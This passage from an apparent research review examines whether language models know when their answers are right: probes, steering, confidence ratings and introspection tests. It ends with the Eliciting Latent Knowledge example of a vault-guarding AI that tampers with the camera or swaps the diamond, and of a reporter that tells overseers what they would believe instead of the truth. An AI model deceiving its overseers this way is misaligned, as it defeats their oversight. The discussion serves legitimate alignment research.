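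Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in newer models, using the same four types of question as the 2025 experiment. With reasoning, a larger share of questions had at least one correct answer in 100 samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 55% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, so part of the benefit comes from extra computation. Much of the rest seems to come from recalling related facts, since giving the model a short list of them with reasoning turned off produced most of the gain.

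Training can make such answers easier to produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's rare correct answers, after which the model recalled them directly and reliably. This method requires the model to find the right answer occasionally, so it would not work on the 7.2% of questions if the model answers them directly. It might work if reasoning first lets the model produce some of those answers. To test this, the same three models could be prompted to reason about these questions. A fair test would compare how often the true answers appear with how often the true answers to other questions of the same type appear in the same outputs, because longer and more varied outputs also contain more lucky guesses.

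## How a spoken confidence is produced inside the model

Some of the information about correctness that a probe finds may never reach the token where the model writes its rating, or the model may mix it with other information on the way. Researchers test this by changing hidden states while the model runs and checking how the rating changes.

### Storage at the token after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces a confidence rating through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The prompt contains a trivia question and the answer the model gave earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to rate the answer with one of ten labels. The prompt ends with a colon, and the hidden state at that colon produces the rating.

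The hidden state at a token can depend only on the text up to that token, and the line break comes before the instructions. If the hidden state at the line break affects the rating, the model began evaluating the answer before it processed any request to do so.

The team tested this first by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a hidden state during the computation. To get the vector, they averaged the hidden states over 25 trials with very high ratings and subtracted the average over 25 trials with very low ratings. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not just mark correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30–35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break, even though probes could read confidence there too.

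A second test, called patching, destroys information and then restores part of it. The team replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, and high ratings fell to the lowest label. Restoring only the line break's original hidden state in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none.

To test whether the model's hidden state at the line break holds a judgment about the answer or just a copy of it, researchers moved that state from one question to another. Moving it from a low-confidence trial to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had much less effect.

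To find the route information takes to the rating, the team then blocked attention so that chosen tokens could not take information from certain earlier ones. The table shows how often this changed the rating.

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Final colon to an unrelated token (control) | about 10% |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| All later tokens to the line break | 20% |
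| All later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| All later tokens except the line break to the answer | 40% |

At the final colon, the model evidently gets its confidence from the line break rather than directly from the question and answer. With a much shorter prompt, blocking the colon's connection to the line break changed 21% of ratings, with the peak in layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's connection to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22–28. The earlier peak for the second connection suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

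The line break is only one of the places where the model stores this information. Cutting it off from all later tokens changed far fewer ratings than cutting off the answer did. When only the line break could still draw on the answer, 40% of ratings changed, so some tokens in the instructions must normally take information from the answer too. The team describes storage and retrieval as the main route but not the only one.

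It is also less certain that the judgment arises automatically while the model answers. The model wrote its answers under a different prompt, which began with the rating instructions. In the main experiment, it read those answers in a prompt that introduced them as its own earlier answers, and this introduction may be enough to trigger an evaluation. Repeating the measurements in ordinary conversations would show whether the introduction matters.

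The patching and swapping results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering. In Magistral, replacing the line break's hidden state with an average did not disturb the rating, probably because the reasoning text contained much of the same information.

### What the stored state contains

Stated confidence is clearly more than a translation of the answer's token probabilities into words. In a linear regression, six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break raised this to about 48%. Another regression in the same study, with different settings, explained about 75% from the hidden state alone, so the exact share depends on the fitting method.

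The team interprets the extra content as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. That may be right, but the extra content does not necessarily concern correctness. In this test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token log-probability. Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two prompts also had a correlation of only 0.63, so a good part of what the stored state predicts may be specific to one prompt.

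### Nearly orthogonal directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. They trained two probes on hidden states from base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's solve rate, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in its stated confidence.

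The weights of a probe form a vector, so the cosine of the angle between two probes measures how closely their directions match. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was below 0.04 in every layer.

The near-orthogonality of the two probes is weak evidence by itself. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and the cosine between two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{3584}\approx 0.017$, so we should expect the probes to be nearly orthogonal unless something aligns them.

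Orthogonal probes can even give almost the same scores. If probes with weights $w_a$ and $w_c$ read the same hidden states, the correlation between their scores is

$$r=\frac{w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top}\Sigma\, w_a)(w_c^{\top}\Sigma\, w_c)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the hidden state's components. Suppose accuracy depends on one component and stated confidence on another, and the two components have a correlation of 0.8. The probes' weights are then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Their cosine is 0, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8.

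Miao and Ungar partly address this problem with further analyses. They extracted ten predictive directions for each property instead of one. The average angle between the two sets was 76–80°, compared with 79° for random sets, but this comparison has the same weakness as the single cosine. They then removed one property's ten directions from the hidden states and tried to predict the other property. Confidence probes kept 96–99% of their explained variance, and accuracy probes kept 72–96%. This shows that different directions carry the two signals, but the two-component example would also pass this test, because removing one component leaves the other intact.

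Two other analyses would catch that example. Miao and Ungar looked for the combinations of the two sets of directions whose scores were most strongly correlated, and the highest correlation in any layer was 0.40. They also predicted each property from the other's directions alone, which explained at most 6% of the variance and usually less than 3%. The two signals therefore have little in common in these models.

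If a model's stated confidence barely follows its accuracy, good probes for the two will share little variance in any representation. The small overlap between the probes is then partly a restatement of the behavior and doesn't explain it. For the readout argument, it matters more that a probe could predict accuracy at all.

### Solving and rating in one reply

Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking for confidence. This time they computed the confidence direction by subtracting the average for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence cases, and computed the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its chances of solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem in the same reply. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem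 interferes with self-assessment.

A cosine of −0.63 is far outside the range expected by chance, but the name does not fit the experiment. The combined prompt asks for the rating and then the solution. The hidden states come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written either, so written reasoning could not have contaminated them. The model may be preparing to solve the problem, or the longer instructions may have changed what the hidden state represents.

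A difference between averages can also reflect any other difference between the two groups, such as problem length. If the directions oppose each other in a way that affects the report, the model should give lower ratings to problems it usually solves than to problems it usually fails. Plotting ratings against accuracy under the combined prompt would test this without using hidden states.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

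Stated confidence may follow something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, published in June 2026, Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence. A later prompt asked whether to show the answer to a user or to abstain. The models did not know about this choice when they gave the rating. The decision–truth gap compares how well the rating predicts the choice with how well it predicts correctness:

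$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

For abstention, the AUROC is the chance that an answer the model stands by received a higher rating than one it withholds.

Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the gap for labeled confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. The median for calibrated token probability was 0.02. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B, answered four question sets. Their stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. For the models that did not reason, the pattern persisted after a warning that it is "better to be safe than sorry" was removed from the abstention prompt.

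A positive gap can arise even if the rating is only an estimate of correctness. In the worked example of 100 answers rated high, medium or low, the AUROC for correctness was 0.74. If the model withholds exactly the 22 answers it rated low, its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is then 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, as large as any that Kumaran found in the models that did not reason.

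Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. Token probability was the best available indicator of correctness in the models that did not reason. If the rating and the decision share only evidence about correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict neither outcome. Kumaran also removed the part of token probability that stated confidence could predict. The table gives median AUROCs.

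| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The part of stated confidence that token probability did not explain still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, though it carried almost no information about correctness. Abstention therefore cannot result simply from applying a threshold to the evidence that token probability captures. Stated confidence and the later decision to abstain must also share some factor unrelated to correctness.

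Kumaran identifies that shared part as readiness to commit, but ordinary error would produce the same pattern. Suppose stated confidence is $C=T+E$, where $T$ is the evidence about correctness and $E$ is a mistake in the model's assessment. If the model abstains whenever $C$ is low, $E$ will predict abstention but not correctness, as in the table. Similarly, a person who sincerely tries to judge whether an answer is right, but overrates it, will both sound confident and stand by it. The residual analysis excludes only errors that affect the rating but not the decision, such as rounding.

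A probe on Gemma 4 31B's hidden states, taken at the token after the answer and before the abstention prompt, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. This difference is partly expected, because the model's own computation determines the decision, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Stated confidence and token probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC about 0.12 lower than the probe's. The model had therefore largely settled whether it would stand by the answer, and its stated confidence expressed only part of that.

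Steering experiments support a causal link between the direction for stated confidence and abstention. Kumaran removed this direction's overlap with the direction for token probability, then steered Gemma 4 along what was left. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

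The size of the gap matters more to users than the distinction between readiness and error. A high rating is a better sign that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

### How much unreported knowledge there is

The 0.66 for correctness from the hidden state was about what the model's stated confidence and token probability achieved together. This test therefore found no additional information about correctness in the hidden state, which raises doubt about whether the readout is faulty at all.

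*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports the same conclusion. In it, Gemma 3 27B answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. At the last token before the answer, hidden states explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability. But they predicted correctness only weakly, and about as well as token probability did (AUROC 0.59 and 0.62, each with a standard error of about 0.02). The correctness information left in the hidden states after accounting for both confidence measures did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

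Steering in that study greatly changed how often Gemma abstained but had little effect on its accuracy when it answered. With strong steering toward low confidence, Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions and was right on 59.2% of the rest. With strong steering toward high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and was right on 53.7% of the rest. Accuracy was only 5.5 percentage points higher when the model withheld most of its answers, so the signal that controls abstention is a poor guide to which answers are right on these questions.

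This may not generalize. A probe placed before the answer cannot use anything the model computes after choosing, and a linear probe trained on 1,000 questions may miss information that more data would reveal. The first limitation doesn't apply to the Gemma 4 result, because that probe read the hidden state after the answer, but it used the same kind of question.

Results differ for open questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on trivia without answer options. The AUROC was 0.55 for stated confidence, 0.70 for the uncertainty in the first token's probabilities, and 0.81 for a probe at a layer and token that Cacioli had designated as primary. The difference between formats is plausible because the token probabilities for four options already summarize how the model weighs every possible answer, while those for a free answer mix doubt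 about the fact with doubt about the wording. A model may therefore hold little internal information about its correctness beyond simple output scores on multiple-choice questions, and considerably more on open ones.

### Steering the report toward the probe

If a probe gives a better estimate than the model's own report, a researcher can steer the report toward the probe's estimate. Miao and Ungar first used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. They had measured how far different steering strengths moved the average confidence rating, so they could look up the strength that should produce the probe's number. They applied it while the model rated its confidence, in a separate run from the one in which it solved the problem.

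On competition mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Steering vectors built from the base models also changed the ratings of their instruction-tuned versions.

This shows that steering can control the report well, but it doesn't make the model any better at reading its own signal. The probe and the lookup table read the signal, and steering makes the model repeat the result. Anyone with enough access to steer a model could print the probe's estimate directly, which would take less computation and avoid the error that steering adds.

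The steering vector may also represent an instruction to sound confident rather than confidence in the ordinary sense. To get a wide range of ratings, Miao and Ungar added notes to the prompt, such as an instruction to assign confidence below 20 for most problems. They then subtracted hidden states with low ratings from hidden states with high ratings on the same question. This removes the effect of the question but leaves the difference between the notes. A vector that represented only the instruction would move ratings just as well.

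### Circuits that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its confidence ratings up. They gave two 3-billion-parameter models prompts containing each model's own wrong answer, then replaced that answer with the right one. For the search, they used only cases in which the replacement sharply lowered the model's confidence. They scored connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks by how much each contributed to the difference in confidence.

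The 3,000 highest-scoring connections, fewer than 0.6% of those possible, alone reproduced roughly 70% or more of the preference for high ratings, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of it. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Tests with substituted answers suggested that this circuit responds to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right. Such a circuit would raise confidence in general, which fits the tendency of small models to report high confidence in nearly everything.

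Weakening the ten most important components improved calibration on questions about lesser-known facts. For Qwen, steering at the best strength reduced calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111. For Llama, replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages reduced it from 0.570 to 0.018.

The Llama result may be much less useful than it looks. Zhao and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.161 after the replacement. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model that is right on a fifth of the questions and rates every answer 20% would have a Brier score of 0.16 and a calibration error of zero. Llama's original scores are consistent with an accuracy of about a fifth, so the intervention may have done little more than lower all its ratings to about 20%. Moderate steering gave a Brier score of 0.146, slightly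 better than a constant rating, with a calibration error of 0.063. The AUROC before and after each intervention would show whether the ratings also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Training on the share of correct samples

A model can also learn to report its confidence better. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then fine-tuned it to state a confidence based on the share of its answers that were correct. The targets ranged from 5% when none were correct to 95% when all ten were. Although the title uses the term "self-consistency", the targets require an answer key, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times has a target of 5% despite being perfectly consistent.

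Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including a rule to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was correct. The rule was meant to keep wrong answers out of the training text, but it also removed nearly all the low targets, leaving 1,107 questions with confidence targets mostly at 95%. The model learned to say 95% almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The result counted as a failure under the registered criteria, which called for stopping the project.

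In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so learning the format alone was not enough. The trained model rated almost every answer either 95% or 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it rated 95% and on 22% of those it rated 5%, so the ratings are useful for choosing which answers to check but badly calibrated as literal probabilities. Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the training text are probably not the cause, since accuracy had fallen just as far without them.

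Cacioli describes the method as compressing a ten-sample signal with an AUROC of 0.999 into a single rating, with a loss of about a quarter. That benchmark is misleading because the signal is the number of correct samples, which can only be counted with the answer key, so no user would have it. The probe is a fairer comparison because, like the trained report, it learned from graded answers. It scored 0.805 on the original model, only slightly above the trained report, though the two scores come from different sets of answers.

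Together with the ConfTuner result on Qwen, this suggests that much of the gap on familiar kinds of questions comes from the model's lack of practice at reporting. The training transferred less well to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where the trained Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Even that gain is hard to interpret, because the way the model formatted and chose its answers also changed a lot. The trained model may have learned to use the hidden state that the probe reads, or it may have learned which kinds of trivia questions it tends to get wrong.

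## Whether a probe reads what the model itself knows

A probe can predict whether an answer is right from cues that have little to do with self-knowledge. The question may look hard to anyone, or the text may contain a visible mistake. Hidden states encode the text, so they carry these cues along with anything the model has computed about its own answer, and a high AUROC does not show which of the two the probe uses. To find out, researchers give the same text to a simple classifier or to another model. They also change the hidden state to see whether the model's behavior changes.

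### What the question gives away

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a badly chosen set of questions can inflate a probe's score. Suppose a test mixes easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the older ones right and the newer ones wrong, so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To prevent this, the paper adds obscure older questions that the model also gets wrong. It also trains a classifier on features of the question, such as its year, topic, length and keywords, and counts a probe as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats this classifier.

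In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to a baseline with question features gave a small gain of about 0.05. The gain shrank to 0.014, with an interval that included zero, when the baseline also included a classifier that read the words of the same 48 tokens of reasoning. The word classifier also did at least as well as the probe at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, picking the right one in 76% of 237 pairs, compared with 71% for the probe.

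Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On three sets of factual questions, these probes kept 54–75% of the original probes' above-chance AUROC. On grade-school word problems they kept none, presumably because difficulty there depends on the structure of the problem. Much of a probe's success on factual questions therefore comes from what the question is about. This success could still reflect something particular to the model, if the model has learned more about some names than other models have.

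### The same question in another model

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a probe reads what the model itself knows by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model read the question, and the probe used the hidden state at the question's last token, before any answer. A model has privileged information if its own states predict its correctness better than any other model's states do.

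On the full test sets, a model's own states did not generally predict its correctness better than another model's states did. Gemma's own states had an advantage of about 0.02 AUROC on factual questions, but they were usually also the best external predictor of the other models' correctness, so Gemma may simply represent questions better.

Testing on full test sets can hide privileged information, because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions. A probe on Llama's hidden states that perfectly predicted Llama's correctness would also predict Qwen's on about 80% of factual questions, without any information about Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes on disagreements, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

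On factual disagreements, a probe on the model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe's AUROC and a perfect score of 1. That was mostly an AUROC gain of 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. There was no advantage on mathematics.

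The team trained the probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. On a disagreement, Qwen is right exactly when Llama is wrong. A probe trained only on such questions could score perfectly without any information about Qwen by learning to detect whether Llama will be right and reversing the result.

The same example shows a weakness in the test. A perfect Llama probe trained on all questions would be wrong about Qwen on every disagreement, for an AUROC of 0. A probe on Qwen's own states would beat it even by guessing. So whatever the rival probe picks up about the rival model lowers its score. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions would hurt both kinds of probe equally, but this effect mainly hurts the rival probe. Judging by their figures, the probes on a model's own states were close to chance on factual disagreements, with AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to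 0.57 averaged over layers.

The penalty can arise only if the rival's hidden states contain information specific to the rival, so the result is still evidence that some models have privileged information about facts. But it doesn't measure how much. A more direct test would train a probe on both models' states together and check, on all questions, how much the model's own states add.

Grading errors could also produce some of the advantage. Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly, on the same questions, and the grader independently fails to recognize 5% of each model's correct answers. The grader would then create false disagreements on about 6% of all questions, more than a quarter of the 20% observed. A model's hidden states might predict how it will phrase a name, and so whether the grader will accept it. That information is specific to the model, but it isn't knowledge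 of whether the answer is correct.

The result for mathematics is also limited, because the probe read the hidden state before the models wrote their reasoning, which could run to 2,048 tokens. A model may have no private information about a math problem at that point and still have some after working through the steps.

### A planted arithmetic error

A probe can also succeed because the relevant fact is in the text. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. They then used a probe to detect whether the conversation so far contained an error. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all four models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models almost never expressed doubt.

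The team planted five kinds of error: adding 1, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and confusing a percentage with its complement. When they trained the probe on four kinds and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever kind they held out. The probe had therefore learned more than how to recognize each kind separately.

The probe may still have relied mostly on visible cues, such as odd digits or implausibly large numbers. A probe on the average of the token vectors reached about 0.91 before the first layer, when the model hadn't computed anything. A probe on the last token alone was at chance at that point, because the last token's vector can't contain anything about earlier numbers until the first layer brings it in. Goel and colleagues take the chance result as evidence that the signal comes from computation, but most of this probe's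 performance appeared after that one layer. A stricter experiment would use each number as the right answer in some problems and the wrong answer in others, so that a probe could succeed only by relating the number to the problem.

The same probe could not predict which of the planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). The contrast with 0.98, which Goel and colleagues treat as their main finding, is close to what one should expect. Every chain in this comparison contained an error, so a perfect error detector would give them all the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained on failures might do better.

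There were also few failures to predict. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the model solved the same problem without the planted error, and the models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems. For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, the accuracies match 25 of 86 problems solved when the error was absent and 24 when it was present. At most 25 of the 86 problems could therefore count as failures, which gives the AUROC a margin of error of at least 0.13.

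In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step to remove the error, then continue from the new result. The share of corrupted chains that the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise correspondingly. For one model, redoing the step corrected 21 of 65 answers and made 16 correct answers wrong. They conclude that the state the probe detects is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

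That conclusion may be right, but the experiment gives it little support. The models fail about 70% of these problems anyway, and according to the paper a planted error lowers accuracy by only 4–8 percentage points, so removing the error could not have helped much. Redoing the step also changes the text, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when only the hidden state changes.

A probe may therefore decode an error that the model doesn't know about. These models register, in the functional sense, a difference between correct and corrupted text. Showing that they know about the error would take evidence that they can use this information, for example by correcting the step or by answering differently when a researcher alters the internal state.

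### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a likely case of a model failing to use information that a probe can decode. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on its final layer identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. The paper calls such information "present but not used". Because the probe read the final layer, the right value may also have ranked high among the model's candidate tokens, in which case the output probabilities would reveal it too.

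Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested more directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads. They took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B, a model they had instructed to answer deceptively. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a limited number of directions called features. They ranked these features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

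Removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13–27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some difference was inevitable, because the team had selected the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The difference was also smaller, 12% against 8.5%, when the team chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Still, much of what this probe reads has little effect on the model's answers.

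Other hidden states clearly do influence what the model does, including the one after the answer, which affects stated confidence. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that this state also predicts which errors a model can correct and, even after accounting for stated confidence, whether it will recognize its own error. When they corrupted the information about the answer, the signal in this state rescued the model's error detection. This is much better evidence than a high AUROC that a model has self-knowledge it can use.

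Even then, the model may be using its opinion of the answer rather than a signal of whether the answer is right. The two usually agree, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at right answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong answers that it endorsed. For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones. Lu computed the direction on mathematics and tested it on film trivia, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that reversed order.

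Such a direction can still work well on ordinary questions. Lu selected cases in which the model's judgment was wrong, so any signal that resembles this judgment must do badly on them, much as a rival model's probe does on questions where the two models disagree. The result matters most for finding errors that the model doesn't notice, because a probe that follows the model's judgment will give those wrong answers a high score.

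### Self-reports against outside observers

Comparison with another model can also test a model's reports. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a model introspects only if its method of judging itself is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a model that judges itself from its own text to a patient who reads a thermometer. The patient can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads it.

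One study tested whether four GPT and Gemini models could accurately report their own sampling temperature. Each model wrote a sentence and then labeled its temperature high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They predicted their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence.

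However, temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect because it rescales the scores after the last layer, so no hidden state contains the setting itself. The only evidence available only to the model is how improbable it estimated the chosen words to be. A model could fail this test and still have privileged information about whether its answers are right.

Other studies of introspection disagree about whether models have privileged access to themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained on records of their own behavior predicted it better than other models trained on the same records. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models. But *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a test of judgments about language in which similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. A fair comparison should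 therefore use a closely related model as the outside observer.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tests whether models can predict their own tendencies, such as how often they abandon a right answer when a user objects. It uses nine sets of tests and twelve model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured behavior across situations.

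| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, with the same items | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

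The averages in the last two rows have an advantage, because errors in individual values partly cancel. In a fairer comparison, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. When asked about harmful behavior, models also gave rates about 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These are tendencies across many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single hidden state represents them. A model could describe its habits poorly and still have information about the answer it has just given. But researchers could easily repeat their comparison with a generic agent for confidence, by asking how likely a capable AI system is to get the question right.

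### When the question changes the state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probes with models' self-ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used these terms functionally and took no position on whether models have experiences. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters held 100 conversations each and rated each state from 0 to 9 after every turn.

Where ratings and probe scores were clearly related, the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in ratings when applied to the reply before the rating question, and 13.6% when applied to the state just after the question. The question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much.

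Steering along a probe's direction usually moved the rating as expected, so the models do use this information. But the rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. Martorell and Bianchi did find a slight preference for the rating's own probe in a more sensitive test.

The same problem could affect measurements of confidence. A probe that reads the hidden state after the model is asked to rate its confidence may measure a state that the request has altered, or the rating the model is about to give. Reading the state before the request as well would show how much this matters.

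If models could change their hidden states at will, that would be strong evidence that they can access those states. An earlier study reported such control, but its models could succeed by writing, or planning to write, text that suited the target. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) prevented this by having models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. The models were told to raise a score that a probe gave them after each turn, but not what the score measured.

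The results moved significantly in the rewarded direction in 45 of 120 settings. All the effects were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from the sentiment dataset. This is at most weak evidence of control. It is not good evidence against access either, because the models also had to work out what the score measured.

### Controls for a claimed gap

To claim that a model registers something particular to itself, a researcher has to rule out the text and other models as sources of the probe's success. To claim that the model uses this information, the researcher also has to intervene on the hidden state.

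| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the text alone, with the same graded answers | The words reveal which answers are likely to be wrong |
| Train a probe on another strong model's states, then add the model's own and test on all questions | Any capable model could make the same prediction |
| Compare right and wrong answers to the same question | The probe tracks only how hard the question is |
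| Compare the probe with the best score computed from output probabilities | The output already contains the information |
| Check grades by hand for each model, especially where models disagree | The probe predicts the grader's mistakes |
| Test on kinds of question or error that were absent from training, with the text classifier alongside | The probe learned cues specific to its training data |
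| Test on right answers that the model rejects and wrong ones that it endorses | The probe follows the model's opinion of the answer |
| Read the hidden state before the request for a rating as well as after it | The request produced the signal |
| Change the state along the probe's direction and along random directions of the same size | The model does not use what the probe reads |
| Have a closely related model rate the same answer from the same text | The report contains no self-knowledge |

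## What the measurements offer for eliciting latent knowledge

All the measurements so far depend on already having the correct answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to get a model to report what it knows when nobody has those answers. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, which regarded the problem as central to aligning powerful AI systems.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for the owner to follow. The system uses a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to a person. Some of these actions keep thieves out, but others look equally good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the tampered video correctly, the model must in some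 form represent the fact that tampering will occur, and that information is its latent knowledge.

The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can answer reliably only in simple cases, so the developer has to train the reporter on those and hope it stays honest on the rest.

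Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the model's own picture of the situation in human terms, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when tampering fools the person but match whenever the person is right, so the training data can't be used to tell them apart. If the people who wrote the training answers made any mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces those mistakes.

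A probe trained on graded answers is a small reporter, so the same ambiguity applies to it. It could reach a high AUROC on questions that people can grade by tracking what people believe rather than what the model registers internally.

### Searching for truth without labels

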